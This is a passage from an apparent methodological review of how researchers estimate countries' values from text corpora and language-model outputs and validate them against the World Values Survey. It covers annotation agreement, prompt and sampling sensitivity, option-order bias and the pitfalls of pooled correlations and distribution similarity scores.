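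The annotators also marked whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. A manifesto might present the same policy as guaranteeing freedom or as threatening public safety. With this label, a researcher can tell a boast about low crime from a complaint about high crime, which a dictionary would count alike. The label still doesn't measure endorsement. People who complain about high crime may value security more than those who boast about low crime, and in a news report the value may belong to a politician the journalist quotes.

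Even experts often disagree about which value a passage expresses. In a sentence about finding qualified drivers to get children safely to school, one annotator saw concern for other people's welfare and another saw the security of society. Scharfbillig and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the curators intervened, alpha was 0.55 for the ten broad values and 0.49 for the 19 finer ones, both below the usual threshold of 0.667. For the broad values, it ranged from 0.37 in German to 0.70 in Greek.

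Classifiers trained on these sentences also make many errors. In a 2024 competition that used the data, the second-best system at identifying values scored an F1 of 0.35, averaged over the 19 values. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the relevant passages and wrongly flags few others. Systems did much better at distinguishing attained from constrained values, with a best score of 0.83.

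Such errors can shrink or create differences between countries. Suppose a classifier finds half of the sentences that express tradition and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 10% of one country's sentences express tradition, the classifier will flag 9.5% in total. If 5% of another country's do, it will flag 7.25%, so a real gap of 5 points shrinks to about 2. If the true figure for a third country is also 10%, but the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the remaining sentences in that country's language, it will flag 14% in total, and the third country will look more traditional than the first. Annotators agree more in some languages than in others, which makes such errors a real concern.

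The labelled collection itself can't serve as an estimate of a country's values. Team leaders deliberately chose articles that seemed likely to express values, because only about a third of ordinary texts do. The subject matter also affects the results. The most common broad values in the collection are security, power, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and conformity. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in surveys usually rank benevolence, or care for those close to them, first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Political journalists write about power because it is part of their job, so its frequency in the news doesn't show that people care more about power than about their families.

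Scharfbillig and colleagues propose comparing value profiles from text with the WVS or the European Social Survey, but they have not done so. Their outside evidence of validity comes from applying a classifier to party manifestos from seven countries. Conservative parties scored highest on tradition, ecological parties on protecting nature, and liberal parties on self-direction. These plausible results suggest that the labels capture real political differences. But manifestos contain what parties choose to print, and a country's voters may hold quite different values.

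### Blogs and tweets against the World Values Survey

Shen and colleagues tested average vectors on personal blogs from 13 countries with many English speakers, including the United States, India, Nigeria and the Philippines. They kept posts that were mostly in English and contained the word "I", from writers with at least five posts. They scored each country on 50 categories. For the nine countries that took part in the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, they correlated these scores with average answers to related survey questions.

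Across countries, bloggers' scores on religion correlated strongly with membership of religious organisations. Some other pairs of measures showed little relationship, and two were negatively correlated. People felt less secure in their neighbourhoods in countries where bloggers scored high on security, and trusted others less where bloggers scored high on trust. Shen and colleagues suggest that people write more about values they feel are under threat.

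That explanation is plausible, but the questions may also account for the reversal. The WVS item measures how safe people feel, not how much they value safety. A country where everyone worries about crime could score low on this item even if its people value safety highly, and the estimate from blogs would then be correct. A better test would use survey questions, such as those in Schwartz's questionnaires, about how important it is to live in secure surroundings.

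The sample of nine countries is also very small, so a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. Shen and colleagues tested ten pairs. If the blogs carried no information and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one pair reached significance. Nigerian bloggers also scored above average across all 50 categories, while Indian and Pakistani bloggers scored below average. Part of any national difference may therefore come from a general tendency to write about personal matters, a problem similar to response styles in surveys.

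Friedman and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with English tweets from 143 countries in 2018. Tweet counts ranged from 310,000 for Kosovo to 1.8 billion for the United States, of which they sampled 25 million. They compared the male or female leaning of themes such as politics, work and childcare with official statistics on gender gaps and with seven WVS items, including whether men make better political leaders and whether university matters more for boys. WVS data existed for 55 of the countries.

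Fewer respondents favoured men in politics and business in countries where words about politics and work leaned female, while more did in countries where words about childcare, community and illness leaned female. The politics score also rose with the share of women in parliament, with an r² of 0.29 (a correlation of about 0.54). This last result may reflect the number of female politicians more than attitudes towards them, because people who tweet about politics in a country with many female politicians will mention women more often, whether or not they approve.

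The method probably made the correlations look stronger than they are. For each theme and statistic, an algorithm could drop words from the theme before computing the correlation, as long as at least three remained. Words that happened to fit that statistic were therefore more likely to stay. Friedman and colleagues don't mention setting aside any countries to check the result. Randomly chosen words did much worse, so luck can't fully explain the correlations, but their size is hard to interpret.

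The same team was more careful in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They used tweets from 99 countries and selected the words using only a fifth of them, though that fifth stayed in the final calculation. The r² between government words and women in parliament was 0.16, and random words never exceeded 0.09 for any statistic. The two analyses used different countries and word lists, so word selection may not explain the whole drop from 0.29. For a survey-based measure of wage equality, no theme had an r² above 0.04.

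Using only English makes the vectors comparable across countries, but it leaves out most of what people write in countries such as Egypt or Brazil. How the people who write in English there differ from the population as a whole is a large, separate question. Using each country's main language instead makes the vectors harder to compare.

### Twenty-five languages and implicit bias

In a 2018 paper, Lewis and Lupyan ran the career–family association test on Wikipedia text in 20 languages, using words translated by native speakers. Their outside measure was the implicit association test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are faster when male words share a key with career words rather than family words, and the difference in speed measures the strength of the association. Lewis and Lupyan averaged by language the results from 663,709 people in 48 countries.

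Speakers of languages with a stronger bias in their text tended to have a stronger implicit bias, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation with stated bias, for which people rated how strongly they link careers and family with men or women, was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. The study doesn't show whether text captures unconscious associations better than stated ones, because with 20 languages the 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 0.05 to 0.76 for implicit bias and from −0.24 to 0.61 for stated bias.

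The published version, *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages* (Lewis and Lupyan, 2020), extended the comparison. It used data from 657,335 participants in 39 countries, according to Women's Agenda's *Research finds gender stereotypes embedded in 25 languages*. The main finding held. The results are correlational, but in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement Lupyan argues that the finding's persistence under various controls suggests that language influences bias. In the same announcement, Lewis acknowledges that critics have faulted the implicit association test for low reliability and limited external validity.

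Using this test also affects what the agreement means. In the 2018 data, implicit bias was stronger in countries where women had more equality (r = 0.46), and the Netherlands had some of the strongest. Stated bias was unrelated to equality. A corpus estimate that matched the implicit test perfectly would therefore rank countries very differently from one that matched an index of women's rights. The WVS comes closer to measuring whether people think men should have careers and women should stay at home, which neither the implicit test nor the rating of associations measures.

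Grammar can distort these comparisons too. In many languages every noun has a gender, and nearby articles and adjectives agree with it. The Spanish word for strength, *fuerza*, is feminine, so it appears with feminine word forms even though strength is stereotypically masculine. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (2022), Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan discuss an association test in Polish that linked women with science and men with the humanities, the reverse of what psychologists had found. The test's list of science words included grammatically feminine nouns.

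They removed the effect in French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. For each language they trained a classifier to tell masculine from feminine nouns, using about 6,000 nouns for lifeless things. This gave them a direction d in the vector space that represents grammatical gender, and they subtracted it from every word's vector:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · d) × d

They repeated the process until the classifier's average accuracy fell from 96% to 50%, which is chance. The measured social biases then grew by an average of 0.24 standard deviations and came closer to implicit bias in the corresponding countries. Lewis and Lupyan's 2018 comparison included all five of these languages and used unmodified vectors, so grammar may account for part of the variation between its languages.

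Even with that correction, countries that share a language also share an estimate, unless a researcher can separate their texts by origin. Text in Spanish, for example, gives one estimate for Spain, Mexico and Argentina together. Lewis and Lupyan had to average the psychological results by language too, which hides any differences between countries that share one.

### Word associations and moral relevance

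The Moral Association Graph replaces running text with a word game. Participants see a cue word, such as "cigarette", and reply with the first words that come to mind. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, score the cue by the share of replies that appear in a dictionary of 1,705 moral words:

moral relevance = replies found in the moral dictionary ÷ all replies

If 30 of 100 replies to "cigarette" are words such as "bad" or "gross", the score is 0.30. The method needs no training, and anyone can check which replies produced the score.

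Ramezani and Xu compared these scores with answers to the WVS moral questions from 2005 to 2022. They used English associations for the United States, Dutch ones for the Netherlands, and Spanish ones from Argentina and Uruguay for those two countries. The graph matched the survey better than older language-based methods and GPT-3.5 did, but less well than GPT-4. The graph did worst on the Spanish data, possibly because the program used to translate the moral dictionary doesn't distinguish the local variety of Spanish.

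This test concerns whether people see a topic as a moral issue, not whether they approve of it. To make the survey comparable, Ramezani and Xu rescaled the answers and removed the minus signs, so strong approval and strong condemnation both count as high moral relevance. An average near the middle of the scale then counts as low moral relevance, which can be badly wrong. Egypt's average of −0.11 on divorce would become 0.11, as if Egyptians hardly considered divorce a moral matter, when many may be torn over it.

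The comparison is also between topics within each population. It succeeds if the graph ranks abortion above a less contentious topic in, say, the Netherlands. With four countries and three languages, it provides very little evidence on whether word associations could rank the countries themselves.

### The same people's writing and survey answers

A more direct test is to have the same people write something and fill in a questionnaire. Chen and Ye did this with 230 native Chinese speakers, who wrote about the principles that guide them and the activities they would like to pursue, and then compared dictionary scores with answers to a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The correlations were small:

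| Broad value | Correlation between text and self-report |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (concern for others) | 0.19 |
| Openness to change | 0.17 |
| Self-enhancement (success and power) | 0.15 |
| Conservation (security, conformity, tradition) | −0.01 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, the two measures share less than 4% of their variation. People who used more conservation words did not report stronger conservation values, but they did report stronger self-transcendence values (r = 0.22). Chen and Ye point out that a Chinese phrase such as "filial piety to parents" combines care for others with respect for tradition, so the dictionary may be unable to separate the two.

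These results are typical. Fischer and colleagues applied an English value dictionary to stories that students and other participants wrote about their lives. The average correlation with self-reported values was 0.07 among 106 people and 0.12 among 152. For stories that another 150 people wrote in response to ambiguous material, the average was 0.01. Fischer and colleagues also cite correlations from the dictionary's original validation, which were 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook posts and 0.12 to 0.31 for essays in which people described their values. The correlations were highest for the essays, as one would expect, since the writers were more or less answering the survey question in their own words. Chen and Ye cite a wider range for the same validation work, from −0.05 to 0.33.

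With correlations this low, a dictionary is of little use for judging what an individual values. It might still work for countries, because averaging across writers reduces noise. Suppose that within every country the correlation between people's text scores and their values is 0.2, and that the variance between national averages is a tenth of the variance between individuals. If the noise in the text scores is unrelated to nationality, the average scores of 25 writers per country will correlate about 0.30 with the true national averages. With 1,000 writers per country, the correlation rises to about 0.89.

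As with surveys, a larger sample does not remove errors that a whole country shares. In writing, these can come from the country's language, its blogging habits or the year's news. If these errors vary between countries as much as the values do, the correlation for a sample of 1,000 writers falls from 0.89 to about 0.67, and a million writers would raise it only to 0.71. So it matters a great deal whether a method treats every language alike.

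The relationship can also have a different direction among individuals than across countries. Within any one country, people who care most about security may write about it more than others do. But a crime wave can make everyone in a country write about security, even people who normally give it little thought. A comparison of countries would then reflect crime rates, even if the text scores were mildly informative about individuals in every country. Two measures can also agree better across countries than across individuals. In Lewis and Lupyan's 2018 data, implicit and stated gender bias correlated at 0.15 across people and at 0.31 across countries. Corpus estimates for countries therefore need to be tested on countries, and direct tests against the WVS so far cover nine countries for blogs, 55 for English tweets about gender, and four for word associations.

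## Getting a value estimate out of a language model

To estimate a country's values from its writing, researchers have to collect texts and find a way to score them. They can instead ask a language model about a country such as Egypt and get an answer in seconds. But a model can give many different answers to the same question, so researchers have to decide which ones to count.

A value estimate has to come from a model's output, because the model has no stored opinion on a topic such as divorce that anyone could look up. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate step picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs normally give the same answer. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the answer may be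 that divorce is acceptable in one run and that it is wrong in the next.

### The default answer, the role and the prediction

The prompt also determines what the answer is about. "How justifiable is divorce?" produces the model's default answer, which isn't an estimate for Egypt even if it resembles what Egyptians told interviewers. "You are a 40-year-old Egyptian woman. How justifiable is divorce?" produces one invented respondent's answer, and a researcher needs many of these to form a distribution. "What percentage of Egyptians would choose each answer?" produces a prediction about the population, which researchers can check directly against a survey. A model could rate divorce at 8 by default, answer 3 as the Egyptian woman and predict a national average of 5 without contradiction.

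Published studies don't always separate these questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with the WVS. Its baseline prompt names no country but asks for percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", so the result is a prediction about people in general, not the model's default answer.

### Four ways to score divorce

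Ramezani and Xu's moral score, described earlier, can be written as:

moral score = average over five pairs of log (probability of approving ending ÷ probability of condemning ending)

The five pairs are "always justifiable" and "never justifiable"; "morally good" and "morally bad"; "right" and "wrong"; "ethically right" and "ethically wrong"; and "ethical" and "unethical". Suppose that for divorce in Egypt the five ratios are 2, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The score is the average of their logarithms (0.69, −0.69, 0, −0.69 and −1.39), which is −0.42. Ramezani and Xu use five pairs because a score from a single pair could have been anywhere from −1.39 to 0.69, depending on the pair.

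The formula has a weakness for the pair closest to the WVS wording. It uses only the last token's probability, and both endings finish with "justifiable", so the ratio compares how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never". If the model gave "never" ten times the probability of "always", the score for this pair would not reflect it.

Other researchers turn the question into a multiple-choice test and read the probabilities of the option letters. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, did this for 2,420 groups of people in 59 countries. They described a group in the prompt, retrieved the 20 most probable first tokens of the answer, kept those that matched an option letter and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if Pew's three options for divorce, "A" (acceptable), "B" (unacceptable) and "C"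 (not a moral issue), have probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, the total is 0.90 and the estimate is 50%, 30% and 20%.

Repeated sampling works without access to the probabilities. The researcher asks the same question 100 times, say, and counts the answers. The result depends on a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p before the draw:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all options

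At a temperature of 1, the shares in the example above stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, apart from random error. At 0.5, they become 66%, 24% and 11%. Near 0, all 100 answers are "acceptable". The same model could make a population look evenly divided or unanimous, depending on the temperature. Ramezani and Xu also tried a version of this method, asking GPT-3 a three-option question five times at a temperature of 0.6 and averaging the answers. The averages matched Pew's survey better than their moral score did, but matched the WVS less well.

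A verbalized distribution is a model's stated estimate of the percentage of a population that would choose each answer option. Asked about divorce in Egypt, a model might reply "A: 20%, B: 60%, C: 20%". This method takes only one request and works with commercial models that reveal few or no probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu included five examples with made-up percentages in the prompt to show the format, and instructed the model not to copy them.

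All four methods assume that a respondent picks one answer, but in one WVS question, people choose up to five qualities that children should learn, such as independence or obedience. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) points out that the shares for such questions need not add up to 100%, and that a limit on the number of choices changes what the reported probabilities mean. Liu, Kaneko and Chu leave the question out. Researchers who want to place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map can't omit it as easily, because the map's autonomy index relies on it.

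### Which method comes closest to human answers

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from the same models: first-token probabilities, percentages stated by the model, and a sequence of 30 answers written in one go, such as "ABBBAAB". They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to turn the model's distribution into the human one, so 0 is a perfect match.

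| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | First-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363, so first-token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess and stated percentages did clearly better. The ranking of models also depended on the method, with GPT-4 nearly the best by stated percentages and the worst by first-token probabilities.

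A simpler experiment shows that a model can have the information it needs and still give inaccurate probabilities. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, but the models reproduced the odds well when they wrote out 30 flips or gave a percentage. With survey questions, too, first-token probabilities put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Flattening them with a higher temperature reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, so its original probabilities were informative but too extreme. Llama's error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

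The comparison is a little unfair to the 30-answer sequences, because a sample that small would have an average error of 0.115 even if it were drawn at random from the true human distribution. The averages also combine two kinds of prompt. One only described the group, while the other also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions, so some of the estimates were not independent of the surveys. Only one of the three datasets was international. The other two covered Americans' political opinions and taste in books. On those two, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers guessing how other groups would answer. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, since people are known to be poor at such guesses.

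Newer tests mostly support stated percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated percentages tended to be more accurate than repeated simulation of individuals across nine behavioural science tasks, except in models specially trained on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second when it simulated individuals and last when it stated percentages. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested choices of travel destinations, a topic far from values, and found that repeated single choices covered a very narrow range while stated percentages covered about 35 destinations.

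Jian and colleagues report that first-token probabilities agree closely with text answers on WVS questions. The two should agree if the model replies with a single letter at a temperature of 1, because repeated sampling then draws from the first-token probabilities. Their finding seems to contradict the results above, but their check compared two ways of recording a model's answers, which can both be far from the survey even when they agree with each other.

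Asking explicitly about a population doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) asked for the probability that a randomly drawn survey respondent had given each answer. Some of the resulting shares were close to the survey's, but others were off by up to 23.5 percentage points.

### Greedy decoding, wording and option order

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier papers, of which roughly ten took a single answer per question from the model. Libovický tested how sampling affects the results, using 143 WVS questions and four small models. He measured the average squared difference from human averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and its answers were sampled,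 it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country. With greedy decoding, the same model was 0.188 away, almost three times the distance between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

Small changes to the prompt can also change a model's answers. For *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six models 249 WVS questions, using eight versions of the prompt that differed in details such as question numbering and the order of the prompt's parts. Answers varied across the eight versions on 56.3% of the questions. On 45 questions, including some on economic equality and sexual freedom, fewer than four versions produced the most common answer.

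Liu, Maturi and colleagues nevertheless consider the average of the eight answers usable, because on 95.5% of the questions more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. This is a lenient test. Many WVS questions have four options, and if the most common answer is the second option, three of the four count as agreement. On a yes-or-no question, every answer counts as agreement. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on any one wording, but it can also hide that a model has no consistent answer.

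Johnson found that even smaller changes, such as capitalising "God" or switching between "organisation" and "organization", sometimes shifted the distribution of answers. Models also chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same thing. She therefore averaged over 6 to 20 versions of each WVS question.

A model's answer can depend more on the order of the options than on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from an American census survey and found that answers depended heavily on the options' position and label, with a bias towards options such as "A". When they randomised the order, the models chose each option about equally often. The models then seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread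 answers.

The same illusion could arise with divorce. A program that picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random would look much more Egyptian than Dutch, even though it contained no information about either country. It would put 30% of its answers in "not justifiable" (1 to 3), 40% in the middle and 30% in "justifiable" (8 to 10). The Egyptian shares are 28%, 55% and 17%, so matching them would require moving only 15% of the program's answers. Matching the Netherlands, where 68% find divorce justifiable, would require moving at least 38%.

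Many of the 43 models were weak by today's standards, but order effects have persisted in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. A researcher can balance this bias by reversing the answer scale in half of the runs.

### Forced choice and the case against cultural alignment scores

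In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether such effects are large enough to undermine comparisons between countries. They gave 180 questions from the WVS and Pew to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied the format by reversing the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation of countries' answers to the same questions. A study that used only one format could therefore mistake a formatting effect for a cultural difference.

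Khan and colleagues also tested a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When they asked it to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked them. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that every time. They conclude that the ranking results largely from the forced choice. But post-training, which uses instructions and ratings to shape a model's answers, may have taught GPT-4o to choose a neutral option whenever it can. The experiment can't settle this, but it shows that a researcher could report equal or unequal valuations by including or omitting the neutral option.

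Prompts that asked models to answer as people from a given country also failed. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another, and 1.94 times as far after an automatic search for better prompts. Part of this gap may come from comparing individual answers with national figures. If half of a country's people answer 1 and half answer 4, no single answer can be close to both the average and the typical respondent. Khan and colleagues did not ask the models for percentages, the method that did best in Meister and colleagues' tests. They do not conclude that survey-based evaluation is fundamentally invalid.

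### Why prompt variants can correlate above 0.96

Liu, Kaneko and Chu report a seemingly opposite result for verbalized distributions. They calculated how closely each model's percentages matched those of each country in the WVS. Then they shuffled the answer options, cut the number of examples in the prompt from five to three, or changed the percentages in the examples, and calculated the scores again. For all eight models and all three changes, the correlation between the old and new country scores was between 0.966 and 0.998.

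These correlations compare the countries' scores, not the models' answers, so they can stay high even when the answers change. Suppose a model's average rating for divorce is 8.5, which is 0.3 from the Dutch average of 8.2 and 3.5 from the Egyptian average of 5.0. If a new prompt raises the rating to 9.5, the distances become 1.3 and 4.5. Every country with an average below 8.5 is now exactly one point further away, so across those countries the old and new distances correlate perfectly, even though the model's answer has changed by a full point.

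The two papers are therefore compatible. Liu, Kaneko and Chu show that some changes to the prompt hardly affect which countries a model resembles most, while Khan and colleagues show that other changes can move the answers by more than countries typically differ. Stated percentages may also be more stable than single answers, but a researcher would have to compare the percentages themselves across prompts to show this.

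### The language of the prompt

Asking a model in a country's own language often brings its answers closer to that country's survey answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested this with eight models in eight languages, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. With an English prompt that named no country, the models averaged 0.812 for China. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised the average to 0.837, asking in English for the answers of people from China raised it to 0.836, and doing both raised it to 0.859. The pattern for Germany was similar, but the benefit depended on the model. GPT-5, for example, scored 0.913 in both English and German once the prompt named Germany.

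Jian and colleagues likewise found that native-language prompts usually help, but that the effect varies between models. Language alone also doesn't specify a country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that prompts in Spanish may push a model towards an average of Spanish-speaking countries, a problem that word vectors also have.

The effect of language can also depend on the wording of the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a questionnaire on political ideology in several languages. With the official wording, only Mistral Large showed a robust difference between Spanish and English on economic questions, but with a paraphrased version, four of the five models did. A researcher who used only the official wording could therefore conclude that language hardly matters.

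### Simulated interviews scored against the WVS

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so some researchers look for values in longer answers. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) had an OpenAI model play people of different ages and sexes from eight countries in an "ethnographic interview". They used six questions and ran each prompt 50 times, which produced 56,400 answers in English.

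A classifier then compared each answer with statements such as "God is very important in my life" and its opposite, "God is irrelevant to my life", and marked whether the answer agreed with each statement, contradicted it or did neither. Benkler and colleagues needed opposite statements because a moderate answer, such as "God is moderately important to me", contradicts both and would look extreme if compared with only one. They combined the results for God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority into a score from traditional to secular, using weights from the Inglehart–Welzel map.

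The test within each country was whether the groups that the model made more traditional were also more traditional in the WVS. The model explained 80% of the variation between groups in the United States and 1% in Nigeria. The share of variation explained doesn't show whether the model got a country's general level right. Nigeria had the second-smallest error of the eight countries (0.308 on a scale from about −3 to 3), so the model was fairly close to the level but wrong about which groups were more traditional. In the Czech Republic, the model explained 57% of the variation, but its error was 1.777.

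The comparison also mixes what people think with what they choose to mention. For these results, Benkler and colleagues used only the answers to a general question about the beliefs, practices and aspirations most fundamental to a person's life. A reply about faith that leaves out abortion counts as neutral on abortion. A simulated devout woman who mentions only God would score −0.70, the full weight for religion. A real woman who is just as devout, thinks abortion is always justifiable and is neutral on the rest would score −0.70 + 0.61 = −0.09, because WVS interviewers ask about both topics. The simulated woman might have given the same answer about abortion if asked.

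### Values in real conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studies the values that the company's model Claude expresses in ordinary use. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users brought Claude a subjective task, such as deciding whether to take a new job. The conversations are split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and across the 20 most common languages on the service.

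Anthropic's researchers started with 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), the company's earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations, and grouped them into 339. Claude labelled each value as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They found four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. The four axes capture 15% of the variation, which The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* specifies is the variation left after those adjustments.

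Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. The models also differed slightly. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations from the average towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

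The study measures how an assistant treats its users, and no survey of a population measures the same thing. WVS interviewers don't ask whether people value brevity or complying with instructions, and people who value brevity in an assistant might not value it in a friend. The results are also grouped by language, so they combine Spanish speakers from Madrid and Mexico City. Adjusting for users' own values makes sense for a study of Claude, but it removes much of the information a researcher would need to learn about the users' societies.

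More warmth in Hindi is therefore not evidence that Hindi speakers value warmth more than Russian speakers do. Claude, which did the labelling, may also detect warmth more readily in some languages than in others, a problem that classifiers of human writing share. A closer counterpart would be a survey asking users in each language how warm or critical they want an assistant to be. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what variation its users want.

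## When agreement with a survey counts as evidence

Researchers usually sum up how well a value estimate matches a survey in a single number. A high number may mean that the estimate captures real differences between countries. It may also be high only because people everywhere condemn acts such as stealing, because the scoring method gives high numbers to weak matches, or because the model's training data included the survey's results.

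### Pooled and within-topic correlation

A pooled correlation treats every combination of a country and a topic as one observation. A within-topic correlation compares countries on one topic at a time. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with scores from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable):

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, survey | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
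| Stealing, estimate | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Divorce, survey | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Divorce, estimate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The six survey scores average −0.2, and so do the six estimates. To get the pooled correlation, subtract −0.2 from every score, multiply each survey deviation by the matching deviation of the estimate, and add up the products (0.35 + 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 2.06). The squared deviations add up to 2.26 for the survey and also for the estimate, so

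pooled r = 2.06 ÷ √(2.26 × 2.26) = 0.91

The estimate ranks the countries in reverse order on both topics, and each within-topic correlation is −1. Yet the pooled correlation is 0.91, which most researchers would welcome.

The pooled correlation is high because stealing and divorce are far apart in both sets of scores. The survey scores have a total sum of squares of 2.26, of which the gap between the two topics accounts for 2.16 and differences between countries for only 0.10. Someone who knew nothing about the three countries and gave them all −0.8 for stealing and 0.4 for divorce would get a pooled correlation of 0.98.

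Published correlations often pool countries and topics. Ramezani and Xu report 0.41 between GPT-3's moral scores and the WVS, over 1,028 combinations of country and topic. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.50 for GPT-4o. Neither figure separates how well the model captures differences between countries from how well it captures differences between topics. Mohammadi and colleagues also calculated a correlation across topics for each country, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the example above, that correlation would be 1 for all three countries, because divorce is rated above stealing in each country in both the survey and the estimates.

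Within-topic correlations do not reveal a constant error across countries. Estimates that are 0.5 too high for every country still correlate perfectly with the survey, so researchers also need to report the average error.

### Scores for whole distributions

When an estimate gives the share of people choosing each option, researchers often use one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If p and q are the survey's and the estimate's shares for an option, and m is the average of the two, then

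JSD = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

Identical distributions have a divergence of 0 and therefore a similarity of 1. Distributions with no option in common have a similarity of 0.

The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Liu, Kaneko and Chu normalise it by the longest possible move:

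similarity = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

Suppose that on a four-option question, 70% of a population choose the first option and 10% choose each of the others. Three estimates would score as follows:

| Estimate | 1 − JSD | Normalised Wasserstein similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 70% choose the second option | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 70% choose the last option | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 25% choose each option | 0.85 | 0.70 |

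If the options run from "very important" to "not at all important", the estimate in the top row is slightly off and the one below it is badly wrong. One minus JSD gives both the same score and ranks equal shares first, whereas the Wasserstein score ranks the top-row estimate above equal shares. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would change a score of 0.63 to 0.40, so even scores with the same name may not be comparable.

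For the Inglehart–Welzel map, the natural score is the straight-line distance between a country's estimated and surveyed positions:

distance = √(horizontal error² + vertical error²)

Errors of 0.3 on one axis and 0.4 on the other give a distance of 0.5. This distance ignores direction, so a model that places every country 0.5 too far towards the secular end gets the same average as one that misplaces each country by 0.5 in a random direction, even though the first preserves the countries' relative positions and the second may scramble them. Errors on separate questions can also cancel when the answers are combined into a position on the map, for example if a model overstates the importance of God and understates national pride.

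### Baselines an estimate has to beat

In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's comparison of eight models with 66 countries and regions, GPT-5 had the highest average similarity, 0.86. The prompt named no country. GPT-5 gave one set of percentages per question, and the researchers compared that same set with every country. The score is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 can distinguish between countries such as Egypt and Canada.

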